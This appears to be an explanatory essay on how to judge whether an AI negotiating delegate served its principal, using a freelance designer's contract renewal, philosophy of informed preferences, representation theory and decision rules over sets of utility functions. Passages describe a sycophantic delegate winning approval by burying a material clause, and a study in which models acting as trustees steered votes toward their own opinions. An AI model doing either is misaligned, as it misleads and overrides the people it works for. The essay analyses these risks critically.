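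The main reason to assume the expert would ask the question is that asking clients what they want is much of what a skilled advocate does. Otherwise, the benchmark would also reward not asking, because a delegate that never asked would be compared with an expert who never asked either. The question takes fifteen minutes of the designer's time, which costs her only 2 cents an hour when spread over the year. If p were equally likely to be 0 or 12, her answer would raise the expert's result by $6 half the time, which is worth $3 an hour on average, or $3,000 a year.

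The argument against this ceiling is that the evaluator has to know what she would have answered. Asking her after the signing may not reveal it, since she might value the rights more highly if she has just lost a client for lack of work to show. If she had never thought about her portfolio, two equally good experts could have got different answers from her, so there would be no single ceiling. A question can also be obvious only in hindsight. If the studio never mentioned the portfolio, a competent expert might have closed at $87 without seeing any reason to raise it.

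On balance, the evaluator should assume the advocate could ask the principal the questions an expert would have seen a need for at the time, but only if the delegate could have asked them too. The evaluator should then deduct the value of the principal's time from the advocate's result. The portfolio question would qualify once the studio had asked for the rights. If nobody asked her that question, the evaluator can report both figures, 0.3 and 0.75, and say which answer each one assumes.

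Some delegates, such as those in Anthropic's *Project Deal*, can't consult their principals once trading has begun. It would be unfair to compare their bargaining with that of an expert who could ask, so the evaluator should use an expert who also had to guess. The difference between the two experts' results is still worth calculating. If the designer doesn't care about her portfolio, it is $6 an hour, and whoever decided that the delegate couldn't contact her is responsible for that loss.

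## Ask what the principal would endorse on reflection

Suppose the delegate signs deal A without asking, and the designer is pleased because $92 an hour is more than she expected. Then a friend reads the contract and points out that it bars her from showing her work for the studio. She thinks about it for a few days and counts the clients who found her through her portfolio. She decides that losing the rights costs her $8 an hour and that each extra 30 days' wait for payment costs her $1 an hour. On those figures, deal A is worth 12 − 1 − 8 = $3 an hour to her, and deal B, which the studio would also have signed, is worth $6.

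The principal has now given two opinions of the same contract, and the second looks like the better guide to whether the delegate served her. Reflective endorsement is the principal's approval of a deal after learning the relevant facts and thinking them over. An evaluator who judges fidelity against it doesn't need her whole utility function, because she can say she would have preferred B without assigning a value to each term.

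### What counts as reflection

Her answer depends on how the evaluator sets up the question, starting with which facts she gets. If she hears only about the portfolio clause, she will compare deal A with her old terms and approve it, since $3 an hour is better than nothing. She will reject it only if she knows that B was available. The evaluator should also limit the facts to those the delegate knew, or could have found out, when it signed. If the studio's next campaign wins an award and she badly wants to show her part in it, she may put a higher price on the rights, but the delegate could not have predicted that.

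Her answer can also change over time. In the first five minutes she is mostly reacting to the number 92. After a month she may have noticed whether any new clients have asked to see the portfolio. No particular moment is the right one, so a workable rule is to stop when her answer stops changing. Reflection also takes time, and a difference of $3,000 a year is worth a few evenings of it, but a second-hand bicycle is not.

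Someone then has to present the facts to the principal, and the presenter may be biased. The delegate knows the most about the negotiation but has a stake in her approval, and a friend may have strong feelings about portfolios.

Finally, the evaluator can ask the principal before or after the signing. Before it, all three deals are available, but the question is hypothetical, and people tend to say yes to more in hypothetical questions than they later take up. After it, she knows what the signed deal is like in practice, but deal B may be gone. She might then keep deal A because refusing it would now leave her worse off, which is the same reason a principal ratifies an unauthorised contract. The evaluator can avoid this problem by asking which deal she would have signed if all three were still available.

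### Informed preferences and a person's good

Philosophers have used a similar idea to explain what makes something good for a person. On one view, a version of which Richard Brandt defended in 1979, what is good for me is what I would want if I knew the facts. This improves on the simpler view that whatever I want is good for me. As *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) points out, I may want a strong drug because I don't know its long-term effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Well-Being* illustrates the appeal of Brandt's approach with an orphan who has lived in a monastery since early childhood. Offered work outside as a cook or a gardener, he sincerely chooses to stay, but his choice tells us little about which life would suit him because he has no idea what the other lives are like. A designer who has worked for one studio for years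 and has never had to look for clients may be in much the same position when she says that she doesn't care about her portfolio.

The best-known version is Peter Railton's. In *Moral Realism* (1986), he imagines Lonnie, who feels ill while travelling abroad and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk would make him worse. Railton also imagines Lonnie-Plus, the same man with full knowledge of his body and circumstances and no faults in his reasoning. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids. On this account, something is good for a person if a fully informed, clear-thinking version of that person would choose it for them.

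Railton asks what the informed self would want *for the uninformed one*, which may differ from what it wants for itself. Shemmer illustrates the difference with a labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving theorems. The actual labourer might not enjoy a hard theorem. Similarly, a designer who knew all of contract law might love arguing over clauses, while the actual designer would much rather avoid it.

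Several objections to this account also matter for an evaluator. Connie Rosati argued that a person may not care what her informed self wants. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, gives the example of someone who hurts her friends by pointing out their faults. Her informed self would have to feel what the friends feel, but she lacks that empathy, so she may not care what that self wants. Rosati and David Sobel also doubted that full information is possible. To compare two very different lives, the informed self would have to know what it is like to live each, and the tastes that make one life rewarding may make it impossible to appreciate the other. Norlin points out that this second objection applies only to *full* information. An account that required only what the person is capable of knowing might satisfy Rosati. The designer needs to know even less to judge a contract, since she only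 has to understand a payment date and a clause about showing her work.

Shemmer raises a different problem. The informed self needs some standard for adapting its own wishes to the person's situation. Telling it to be benevolent is circular, because benevolence means promoting the person's good, which is what the account was meant to explain. Zhuang (2025) similarly argues that Railton's account either has no authority over the person or is circular. Shemmer suggests a modest limit that helps in practice, which is that the informed self should give only advice that somebody could justify to the person, or at least to someone she has good reason to trust.

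David Enoch asked why we should idealise a person's wishes. We replace a watch's battery because there is a correct time for it to show. But if a person's wishes *made* things good for them, Enoch argued, there would be no independent answer for better-informed wishes to get closer to. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that the extra information ensures that the person's preference is about the deal as it really is. That seems right for the designer. When she was pleased with deal A, she thought it paid $92 and let her keep her portfolio, but nobody had offered her such a contract.

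Fidelity concerns what the principal would approve of, which may or may not be what is good for her, so an evaluator can leave most of this dispute to philosophers. The literature still gives some guidance on how much reflection to ask for. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, distinguishes the preferences people happen to have, the *informed* preferences they can actually form with accurate information and careful thought, and the *ideal* preferences they would have with complete information and unlimited mental powers. He defends basing welfare on the informed kind. Informed preferences also suit an evaluator, because the designer can form them over a weekend, whereas nobody can check what her ideal preferences would be.

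### Delegates and trustees

If an AI delegate expects its principal to change her mind once she knows more, should it act on what she said or on what it thinks she will say later? Political theorists have long argued over a similar question about elected representatives. They reserve the word "delegate" for a representative who follows the voters' preferences, and call one who follows their own judgment about what should be done a "trustee", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Political Representation* explains.

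Edmund Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* (1774) makes the classic case for trustees. Burke told the voters who had just elected him that a representative owes them his judgment as well as his hard work, and betrays them if he gives up that judgment to their opinion. He objected to binding instructions partly because they put the decision before the discussion, and because the people deciding might be 300 miles from those who heard the arguments. The designer's seven-word mandate also puts the decision first, since she wrote it before the studio had offered anything. But her delegate can message her quickly, while a message to Bristol would have taken days.

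Burke's argument also supports a trustee negotiator less than it first appears. He said Parliament deliberated for the whole nation and was not a congress of ambassadors, each defending a hostile interest. A contract negotiation is a meeting of advocates for opposed interests, so the general good gives the designer's delegate no reason to overrule her. Burke's own voters didn't endorse his judgment on reflection either. According to the editor's introduction to *Mr. Edmund Burke's Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, he had displeased them so much by 1780 that he withdrew from the poll and took a safe seat elsewhere, though he may well have been right on the issues.

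Hanna Pitkin, whose 1967 book still frames the debate, thought theorists should stop trying to reconcile the two models and should protect the independence of both the representative and the represented. Andrew Rehfeld, in *Representation Rethought* (2009), thinks the contrast combines three separate questions: what the representative aims at, whose judgment they use and how responsive they are. Answering each separately gives eight types of representative instead of two. A hired negotiator works for the principal's interests alone, so the aim is settled, but it is still open whose judgment of those interests counts. Under reflective endorsement, the principal's judgment counts, after the negotiator has told her what it knows.

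Jane Mansbridge's work on accountability suggests how to find out what a principal would endorse on reflection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she distinguishes punishing a representative from asking them to explain what they did and why. In the fuller form of explanation, both sides ask and answer questions and find out whether they still want the same thing.

Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested what language models do in each role. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 invented American voters, then gave these to four models, all now old. In the delegate role, the model predicted how each person would vote on a policy. In the trustee role, it estimated how a "yes" and a "no" would affect that person's welfare, on a scale from 0 to 100, in each of the next six five-year periods. The researchers added up each option's scores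 with the formula

U(α) = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

and chose the option with the higher total. When α is close to 1, the distant years count almost as much as the next five. A second version used just one short-term and one long-term score.

The researchers also asked each model for its own opinion of every policy. On contested questions, the trustee votes moved towards that opinion. GPT-4o's votes matched its own view 63% of the time as a delegate and 83% as a trustee with a long-term outlook, and the other three models' votes shifted in the same direction. Averaged over the four models, support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. The votes cast for Republicans changed most, agreeing with the models' opinions 19% of the time in the delegate role and 62% in the trustee role. For Democrats, agreement fell slightly, from 92% to 86%.

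The trustee role had some benefit on questions where experts largely agree. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. But the models' own opinions matched the experts' on all of those questions, so the same pull towards a model's opinion could explain both results. The voters were invented, so Fulay and colleagues couldn't ask them whether they endorsed the votes cast in their interest, and left that question for future work.

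The likely result is a negotiator that protects portfolio rights for every freelancer, on the assumption that they all ought to value their portfolios. That would have pleased this designer, but a designer who has never kept a portfolio would have lost money.

### Predicting the verdict

An evaluator scoring thousands of deals can't ask every principal to reflect on each one, and will have to predict some of the answers. Medicine has long relied on similar predictions. When a patient can no longer decide, the substituted judgment standard requires the surrogate, usually a relative, to choose as the patient would have chosen. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies that asked patients what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations and asked their surrogates to guess the answers. The surrogates were right 68% of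 the time across 151 scenarios, 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 paired answers.

Surrogates did no better if the patient had chosen them, or if they had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand. This suggests that a briefing conversation may not enable a delegate to foresee its principal's considered view. The designer's case should be easier in one respect, because people know more about late payment than about life support. Patients may also be hard to predict because their preferences change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably.

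Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical alternative in 2014. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) describes it, researchers would survey many people about their circumstances, their values and the treatment they would want, then use the results to estimate what a similar patient would choose. Earp and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, think such a model might well predict choices better than most relatives, at least for patients whose wishes are not too unusual. They propose a more individual version, a language model trained further on what the patient has written, such as social media posts.

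Critics of the statistical version object that a decision about a patient should rest on that patient's values, as *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) recounts. The designer could make the same complaint if an evaluator assumed that she opposed deal A because most freelancers of her age and income would oppose it. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) notes that prediction matters most where no treatment is medically superior and the choice depends on how the patient weighs the risks. In these cases, a group average is also least informative about one person, unless the group shares that person's values.

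There is little evidence that the predictors work. *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* (2024), a review of models that forecast how patients will rate their own health after treatment, found poor to moderate performance. It also notes that any predictor of this kind is hard to test, because nobody can learn what patients would have said once they have lost the capacity to decide, and those who survive judge with hindsight. Predictors for AI negotiators are easier to test because most principals are available. Evaluators can predict the verdicts for a few hundred deals, ask a random sample of the principals and measure how often the predictions were right.

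An evaluator whose verdicts were right 68% of the time should expect to misjudge about 16 of 50 renewals. Averaging would partly cancel out random mistakes, but not mistakes that all leaned towards the evaluator's own view of what freelancers should want, as the trustee votes leaned towards the models' opinions.

### How far to trust a verdict

Asking the principal directly avoids the errors of prediction, but people's answers about what they want can be surprisingly unstable.

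In 2005 the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues published an experiment in which people looked at pairs of photographed faces and pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to swap in the other face. Most people didn't notice and gave reasons for a choice they had not made, sometimes mentioning features that the face they had picked lacked. The researchers called this choice blindness. They later found similar results with jams and with opinions on moral questions, and found that people who had accepted a swapped face tended to like it more when they chose again.

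So the designer could justify deal A by saying, "I never used the portfolio much anyway," even though her delegate made the decision. Her reasons alone don't show that the preference is hers. People care less about a stranger's face than about their income, though, so she would probably notice if somebody swapped $92 for $86.

The price a person names can be influenced by a number they have just seen. In a 2003 study, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec had business students write down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, say whether they would pay that price for each of several products, and then give the most they would pay. Those with the highest digits offered about $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those with the lowest offered about $16. Some later experiments have found much weaker effects. Although the digits affected how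 much the students offered, nearly everyone offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball. This suggests asking the designer to rank whole deals before asking her to price a single clause. If the delegate opens with "Would you give up the rights for $2 an hour?", the $2 may lower whatever figure she gives next.

Asking people about a preference can also create it. Railton conceded in a footnote that merely reflecting on our preferences tends to affect the ones we express, but he thought this was a reason for caution, not for giving up. The economist Douglas Bernheim, whom Fumagalli quotes, holds that people often add up the many aspects of an experience only when they have to choose. If he is right, the designer may have had no figure in mind for her portfolio until her friend raised the subject.

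Under Bernheim and Antonio Rangel's rule, one option is clearly better for a person than another only if she never chooses the other when the first is available. If her choices depend on how the options are presented, the rule does not rank them, unless one of the choices came from a demonstrable mistake about what the options were. The designer's first "yes" to deal A came from such a mistake, so an evaluator can set it aside. If she had known all the terms and still chosen A when the summary began with the rate and B when it began with the rights, the evaluator should record that she has no settled preference between them.

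The rule still allows some conclusions when her figures vary. With the cost of waiting fixed at $1, deal A is worth 11 − p, where p is what losing the rights costs her, so it beats deal B only if p is below $5. Suppose she says $6, $8 or $9, depending on how she is asked. Deal A is then worth between $2 and $5, which is less than B's $6 whichever figure is used, so B is still the better deal. If her answers ranged from $4 to $9, deal A would be worth between $2 and $7, and the rule would not allow a conclusion about which deal is better.

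### Approval won by presentation

A delegate can therefore win approval without getting a good deal. If its developers train or rate it on whether users approve, it can do better by bargaining well or by describing the result well, and describing is often easier. Its summary of deal A could truthfully read, "I got you $92 an hour, a 15% raise, on the studio's usual payment and usage terms." The legal duty to disclose material facts would require it to mention the missing portfolio clause, but it could still do so in the ninth line, after eight lines of good news. Fulay and colleagues link their delegate role to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to give users the agreement they want at the expense of their longer-term interests. A sycophantic delegate would be best at getting approval on first reading.

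The first safeguard is neutral disclosure. Someone other than the delegate, or a fixed form, should set out each term's old and new versions and what the change means in practice. Patient decision aids are a possible model. *A systematic review of quantitative health preference methods to support value clarification* (van Til, Peay and colleagues, 2026) describes them as educating patients about different options and their outcomes. A second copy of the delegate's model is a doubtful choice for the job, since it may make the same judgments about what matters.

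The principal should also see the alternatives, including her present terms and any other deal the counterparty would have signed. Sobel describes how a careful tester would find out somebody's favourite ice cream by cleansing the palate between flavours, changing the order and keeping everyone involved from knowing which answer to hope for. An evaluator can likewise give the designer A, B and C as three unsigned drafts, in random order, with no hint of which one her delegate signed. If she picks A, her choice can't come from loyalty to a decision already made. The evaluator has to do this before the delegate reports back, because it works only if she hasn't yet heard the result.

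Waiting before asking the principal reduces the influence of her first reaction, and asking twice shows whether her answer is stable. She may remember her first answer and repeat it, so the second round should use a different order and opening question. Repeated questions take time and patience, so it makes sense to reserve the full procedure for a sample of deals and for those where a lot of money or a permanent right is at stake.

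### The designer's answers

With p at 8 and a at 1, deal A is worth $3 an hour to the designer, deal B $6 and deal C $4.50. Whether she approves of deal A still depends on the question she is asked.

| Question to the designer | Her answer | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Are you happy with $92 an hour? | Yes | She is judging the rate alone |
| Knowing about the clause, would you go back to your old terms? | No | Deal A is still worth $3 more |
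| Would you have signed A, B or C? | B | It is worth $6 |

The third answer is the only reflective endorsement an evaluator can use. By that standard, the delegate that signed A cost her $3 an hour, or $3,000 a year, even though A is worth exactly what she would have averaged negotiating alone. A delegate that signed C would have cost her $1,500 a year.

The designer never mentioned her portfolio, which came up only on reflection. The standard's main strength is that, unlike the floor, it can account for wishes she would not have acted on by herself because she took them for granted or had no occasion to notice them.

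But it is hard to tell whether she held the preference behind her $8 figure before anyone asked. She may have relied on the portfolio for years, and her old emails may be full of clients who say they found her through it. In that case, the delegate could have learned of the preference. Or she may never have thought about it until a friend who found the clause outrageous gave her both the worry and the size of the figure. A calmer friend might have left her at $3, which would make deal A worth $8 an hour to her and better than deal B. An evaluator should therefore look for signs that the preference existed before the question. If there are none, and her answer changes with how the question is asked, the delegate is still at fault for not telling her about the clause, but the evaluator can't say that it signed the worse deal.

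## Score the deal under every utility function the instructions allow

The designer might put the cost of losing her portfolio rights anywhere from $4 to $9 an hour, depending on how somebody asks her. An evaluator who has to pick one number for the value formula is guessing. The compatible set contains every utility function that fits what the principal has said and done. The evaluator can instead score the deal under each function in this set and see which conclusions hold under all of them.

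### A set of functions in place of one

In the theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944, one utility function describes a person who can rank any two options. They conceded that people may not always be able to, and remarked that a theory without this assumption would need a utility with many dimensions, but they didn't develop it. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2002), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, did so with a set of functions, U:

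X is at least as good as Y for the person if, and only if, u(X) ≥ u(Y) for every u in U

If X is a gamble, u(X) is the average value of its possible results. If the functions disagree about which of X and Y is better, the person has no ranking of the two. For the person torn between a job abroad and one near elderly parents, some functions give most weight to money and others to family. Adding $100 a year to the pay for the job abroad doesn't put it ahead under all of them.

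Such a set exists for anyone whose preferences don't run in circles and meet two further conditions. Mixing both options with the same third one must not change which the person prefers, and a ranking that holds along a series of ever closer options must also hold at its end. (There is also a technical condition on the possible prizes, which any finite list of deals meets.)

Dubra and colleagues also show that there is always a single function that agrees with every ranking the person has. But that function ranks the pairs the person is undecided about too, and no one can tell from it which pairs those were. A delegate that fills gaps in its principal's instructions with a best guess loses the same information.

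A set of utility functions can also represent what an outsider doesn't know about the principal's preferences. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) assumes that the user has a definite utility function and that the software acting for the user knows only some limits on it. The arithmetic is the same whether preferences are incomplete or just unknown to the software, but asking questions helps only when they are unknown, because a principal who can't rank two deals has no ranking to reveal.

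### Cutting the designer's set down

Each piece of evidence rules out the utility functions that conflict with it. The designer's formula has two unknowns: a, how much worse the deal gets for her with each extra 30 days' wait for payment, and p, how much worse it gets if she loses the portfolio rights. Neither should be negative, because she has no reason to prefer being paid later or losing those rights.

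Past choices can supply upper limits. Suppose that two years ago she gave another client the same rights for an extra $12 an hour. If that work mattered to her portfolio as much as the studio's does, p is at most 12. Suppose also that she has never offered anyone a discount for paying early, so her record doesn't limit a. The evaluator can then use the cost of borrowing. Waiting another 30 days leaves about $6,700 of her income outstanding, and borrowing that much would cost her $3 an hour only if a lender charged 45% a year, so a is probably at most 3. The set is now a rectangle, with a running from 0 to 3 and p from 0 to 12.

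Her answers to questions would cut it further. If she said that losing the rights would cost her at least $5, that would trim one side of the rectangle. If she said she preferred deal B to deal A, that would rule out every function in which a and p add up to less than 6, which removes a corner. Boutilier and colleagues use both kinds of question. Limits on single numbers make the computation easier, but people usually find it easier to compare whole deals.

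A firm instruction such as "never sign away my portfolio" rules out deals without changing the utility functions. An evaluator who mistakes a mild wish for a firm limit will reject deals the principal might have liked.

The set of utility functions used to judge the delegate's choice reflects only what the principal had said by the time the deal was signed. Anything she says later belongs in a second set, which is used to assess how well the deal turned out for her.

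### Rules that compare deals one function at a time

One deal dominates another if it is at least as good under every function in the set and better under at least one. Deal B is worth $6 an hour whatever a and p are. Deal C is worth between $4 and $5.50, so B dominates C. A delegate that signed C when it could have had B made a mistake, assuming only that the designer's true function is in the set.

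A deal is maximal if no other available deal dominates it. Deal A is worth between −$3 and $12, so it is sometimes better than B and sometimes worse, and both are maximal. A deal is E-admissible if it is the best available under at least one utility function in the set. A is best when a + p is less than 6 and B is best when it is greater than 6, so both are also E-admissible.

Maximality and E-admissibility can give different answers when there are more than two deals. Suppose the studio also offers deal D, which pays $87 after 30 days and lets her show half of the work. If losing half the rights is half as bad for her as losing all of them, D is worth 7 − p/2. It beats B only when p is under 2, and it beats A when p is large, so neither dominates it and it is maximal. But A beats D whenever p is under 2, so D is never the best of the three and is not E-admissible.

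Tossing a coin between A and B would be better for her on average than D under every function in the set, by at least 50 cents an hour, which is an argument against D. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, makes this argument about sets of probabilities, where the same rules apply. His example is a set of bets on a coin whose probability of heads is somewhere between 28% and 70%. One bet pays 2.35 whether the coin lands heads or tails. No other single bet beats it at every probability, but choosing at random between two of the others, in the right proportions, would average 2.4 either way. Troffaes counts this in favour of E-admissibility. The argument is weaker for a designer who signs one contract a year, because she signs too few for her results to average out.

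All three rules use only comparisons within each function, so the functions' units don't matter. As evidence narrows the set of functions, fewer deals pass, which is as it should be. The drawback of E-admissibility is that it is lenient, clearing any deal that would be best for even one conceivable version of the principal. Deal A passes because the set includes a designer who doesn't care about her portfolio, even if there is little reason to think the principal is that designer.

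### Worst cases, regret and shares

The other rules produce numbers, but they need more assumptions. They compare amounts across utility functions, which makes sense only if every function uses the same unit. The designer's functions do, because each gives a deal's value in dollars an hour.

Under the worst-case rule, the evaluator prefers the deal whose lowest value across the set is highest. The lowest values are −$3 for A, $6 for B and $4 for C, so B wins. The rule ignores how much more than that a deal might be worth to her, so a raise of one cent an hour, with nothing else changed, would count as better than deal A.

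Regret is how much worse a deal is than the best available one, under a given utility function. A deal's maximum regret is the largest regret it could cause:

maximum regret of X = the largest u(Y) − u(X), over every available deal Y and every u in U

Deal A's largest regret is $9, which occurs when the designer has a = 3 and p = 12, because A is then worth −$3 and B is worth $6. The largest regrets for B and C are $6 and $8, which occur when the designer has a = 0 and p = 0 and could have had $12 from A. Under the minimax regret rule, the best deal is the one with the smallest maximum regret, which is B.

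Boutilier and colleagues describe this as choosing a deal and then letting an adversary pick the user's utility function from the set. They credit the idea to Leonard Savage, who couldn't defend it categorically. They defend minimax regret on practical grounds. It gives a guarantee, and clients of some procurement software had complained that a good average result didn't reassure them when the system might have missed a better deal. With deal B, the guarantee is that she loses at most $6 an hour compared with the best of the three deals, whichever utility function is hers.

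Oddly, the rule can favor a deal that is never the best one for her. If deal D is available, the rule ranks it above B because D's maximum regret is only 5. An evaluator may accept this, since D is a hedge and many advocates would hedge for a client they couldn't reach.

The second is harder to accept. Suppose that, instead of D, the available deals had included one in which the studio paid $96 for the rights after 30 days. That deal is worth 16 − p. It raises B's maximum regret to 10 and leaves A's at 9, so a delegate that signed A appears to have done better than one that signed B. Without the $96 deal, the delegate that signed B appeared to have done better. The designer's wishes haven't changed, and neither delegate got the $96. Two evaluators who disagree about which deals were available can therefore disagree about which of two signed contracts was better.

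The last measure is the share of the set in which one deal beats another. It depends on how likely each function is, and the simplest choice is to treat all the functions as equally likely. The rectangle has an area of 3 × 12 = 36, and the corner in which a + p is under 6 has an area of 13.5, so A beats B in 37.5% of the set. A beats the floor of $3, her average result alone, when a + p is under 9, which is 62.5% of the set. The share doesn't show how large the gains and losses are. A can beat B by as much as $6 and lose to it by as much as $9. On average, A is worth $4.50 to her.

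| | Deal A | Deal B | Deal C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value, in dollars an hour | −3 to 12 | 6 | 4 to 5.50 |
| Normalised score, against the best of the three | −0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.33 to 0.92 |
| Dominated | No | No | Yes, by B |
| Best under at least one function | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum regret | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| Share of the set in which it is the best | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Share of the set in which it beats the floor of $3 | 62.5% | 100% | 100% |

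If the evidence narrowed the set to a single utility function, all of these rules would pick the same deal. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues make this point about the worst-case rule, maximality and E-admissibility in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*.

### What a question is worth

A set of utility functions also lets the evaluator estimate the value of the questions the delegate did or didn't ask. If every function in the set is equally likely, B is worth $6 on average and A is worth $4.50, so a delegate that can't ask should sign B. Suppose the delegate instead asks the principal what the portfolio rights are worth to her. If she says less than $3, A is better however much she minds waiting, and if she says more than $6, B is better. There is a 75% chance that her answer will settle the choice.

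The value of asking the principal for p comes from being able to choose a better deal. Once the delegate knows p, deal A is worth 10.5 − p on average, so the delegate should switch to A if p is under 4.50. Averaged over all her possible answers, the chance to switch is worth 84 cents an hour, or about $844 a year, while a quarter of an hour of her time costs $20.

Asking about the wait for payment instead would be worth nothing. Even if she didn't mind waiting at all, A would average only $6, the same as B, so no answer would give the delegate a reason to switch. The question is useful only if she has already valued the rights at between $3 and $6, in which case it is worth about $125 a year on average.

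*The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation* (Baarslag and Kaisers, 2017) builds this reasoning into a negotiating agent that asks its user a question only if the expected improvement in the final deal outweighs the bother to the user. In the paper's example, Alice's agent trades energy with a neighbour. It can offer a safe deal with a known value or a later deal worth anywhere from 0.5 to 1 to her. Asking whether the later deal is worth more than 0.75 to her helps only if the safe deal is worth more than 0.625, because otherwise the agent would offer the later deal first whatever she answered. The question is also less valuable when the neighbour is more likely to turn either offer down, because knowing Alice's preference doesn't help if the neighbour won't accept the deal.

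A question that reveals more about the user can be worth less. Asking the designer whether the rights are worth more than $6 would cut her set in half, and the answer would be worth $750 a year. Asking whether they are worth more than $4.50 would split the set unevenly, but the answer would be worth $844, because that is where the delegate's choice changes. Baarslag and Kaisers found the same pattern in simulated negotiations over laptops, flight bookings and an even split. At every cost per question they tried, their agent did better than agents that asked whichever question had an answer closest to 50-50. It also beat an agent that never asked, as long as each question cost less than 6% of the most the user could gain.

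Better still, the designer's delegate can show her deals A and B and ask which she prefers. Her answer takes both unknowns into account and is worth $875 a year, and the delegate doesn't have to mention a figure that might influence her.

*Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation* (Baarslag and Gerding, 2015) gives an earlier model for choosing the order of questions. It treats each possible deal as a closed box, which the agent can open at a cost by asking the user what the deal is worth. The economist Martin Weitzman solved this problem in 1979. Each box gets an index, the value z at which the expected gain from finding something better than z equals the cost of opening the box. The agent opens boxes from the highest index to the lowest and stops when the best value it already has is higher than every remaining index.

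In one example, an agent is buying software. One offer could be worth anything from 0 to 1 to the user, and another between 0.4 and 0.6. Both average 0.5, but the agent should ask about the first, because it might turn out to be worth 0.9, and the agent could then accept it at once. The second can't be worth more than 0.6. In this model the agent may not send or accept any offer whose value it hasn't checked, because an unchecked offer might be worse than no deal. A delegate that followed this rule would have had to ask before signing deal A.

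Both models assume that the user answers truthfully and accurately, which real principals often don't. They also start from a probability for every possible preference. Boutilier and colleagues avoid the probabilities by choosing questions that reduce maximum regret. If the designer says that losing the rights would cost her $4, deal A is worth between $5 and $8 to her. The delegate can then sign A without another question, with a maximum regret of $1 an hour, compared with $2 for B. In Boutilier and colleagues' experiments, asking about whatever affected the current best choice worked much better than reducing the largest uncertainty overall.

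### Agents that start with an incomplete ranking

Most negotiating agents built in the decades before language models received their users' preferences in full. Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *When Will Negotiation Agents Be Able to Represent Us?*, list missing preference information among the main obstacles to using such agents in real life. They recommend asking users for their preferences during the negotiation, when the agent knows which answers matter, because they won't sit through a long interview beforehand. They also warn that a model detailed enough to capture what a user wants may be too complicated for the user to check, so they suggest keeping two, an accurate one for the agent and a plainer one for conversations with the user.

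The 2020 Automated Negotiation League, part of a yearly international competition for negotiating agents, centered on missing preferences. Each agent received a ranking of only some of the possible deals, from the user's worst to the user's best, and could ask the user to place another deal in it for a penalty. *Baseline Strategies for the ANAC Automated Negotiation League* (Ninagawa, Mohammad and Greenwald, 2021) describes agentKT, one of the finalists. When negotiating the plans for a party with five features to settle, agentKT changed one feature of the user's ideal party at a time, such as the music from jazz to classical. The further the change lowered the party in the ranking, the more important it took that feature to be. It then asked the user to place three deals it was likely to propose.

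However, agentKT turned the answers into a single utility function with preset weights. The most important of five features always counted three times as much as the least important, whether the user slightly preferred it or cared about nothing else. Its designers call this a heuristic, and the short negotiations left little time for a better method. An evaluator has more time and doesn't have to rely on preset weights. *Automated Negotiations Under User Preference Uncertainty* (Tsimpoukis, Baarslag and colleagues, 2019) also estimates a user's values from partial information, using linear optimization, and reports that the estimates quickly became accurate in simulated energy trades.

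Magra, Baarslag and Spreij (2023), in *Querying User Preferences in Automated Negotiation*, keep the whole set of allowed utility functions and work out how fast questions can shrink it. They assume that the user's value for a deal is a weighted sum over its terms, and that the agent knows the user's best and worst option on each term but not the weights. The agent asks which of two terms matters more, then keeps adding a term to the side that matters less and asking again. Each answer halves the set, so four questions about a contract with five terms leave a sixteenth of it. An agent that asked random questions, avoiding pointless ones, was left with a set at least as large as this method's in 74% to 90% of trials. But the researchers measure the set's size by treating all combinations of weights as equally likely, and, as the designer's $6 question showed, halving the set isn't always the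 best use of a question.

A less ambitious design lets the principal make the final choice. *Partial Preferences for Mediated Bargaining* (2014) gives the example of Bob, who wants piano lessons. Carl offers a class of five for $15 a person or private lessons for $35, and Mary offers a class of three for $20 a person or private lessons for $40. Bob's agent removes the offers that his stated preferences rule out and gives him a short list to choose from. This uses maximality as a filter, and Bob can still apply reasons he never told the agent.

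*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* applies the same logic to language models, using a household-planning assistant. A language model makes it easier to ask a question in ordinary words and interpret the reply, but the delegate still needs some estimate of what the principal might want to tell which question is worth asking.

### Where a set can mislead

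The evaluator chooses the limits of the set, and those limits can decide the verdict. Here the upper limit of 12 on the designer's p rests on one contract from two years ago. If the limit were 6, deal A's maximum regret would be 3, B's would still be 6, and the minimax regret rule would favour A. If the limit were 24, A's maximum regret would be 21. The verdict changes when the limit passes 9, so an evaluator could pick a limit to clear or condemn a delegate. It is safer to write down each limit and the reason for it before looking at the signed deal, and to report where the verdict would change.

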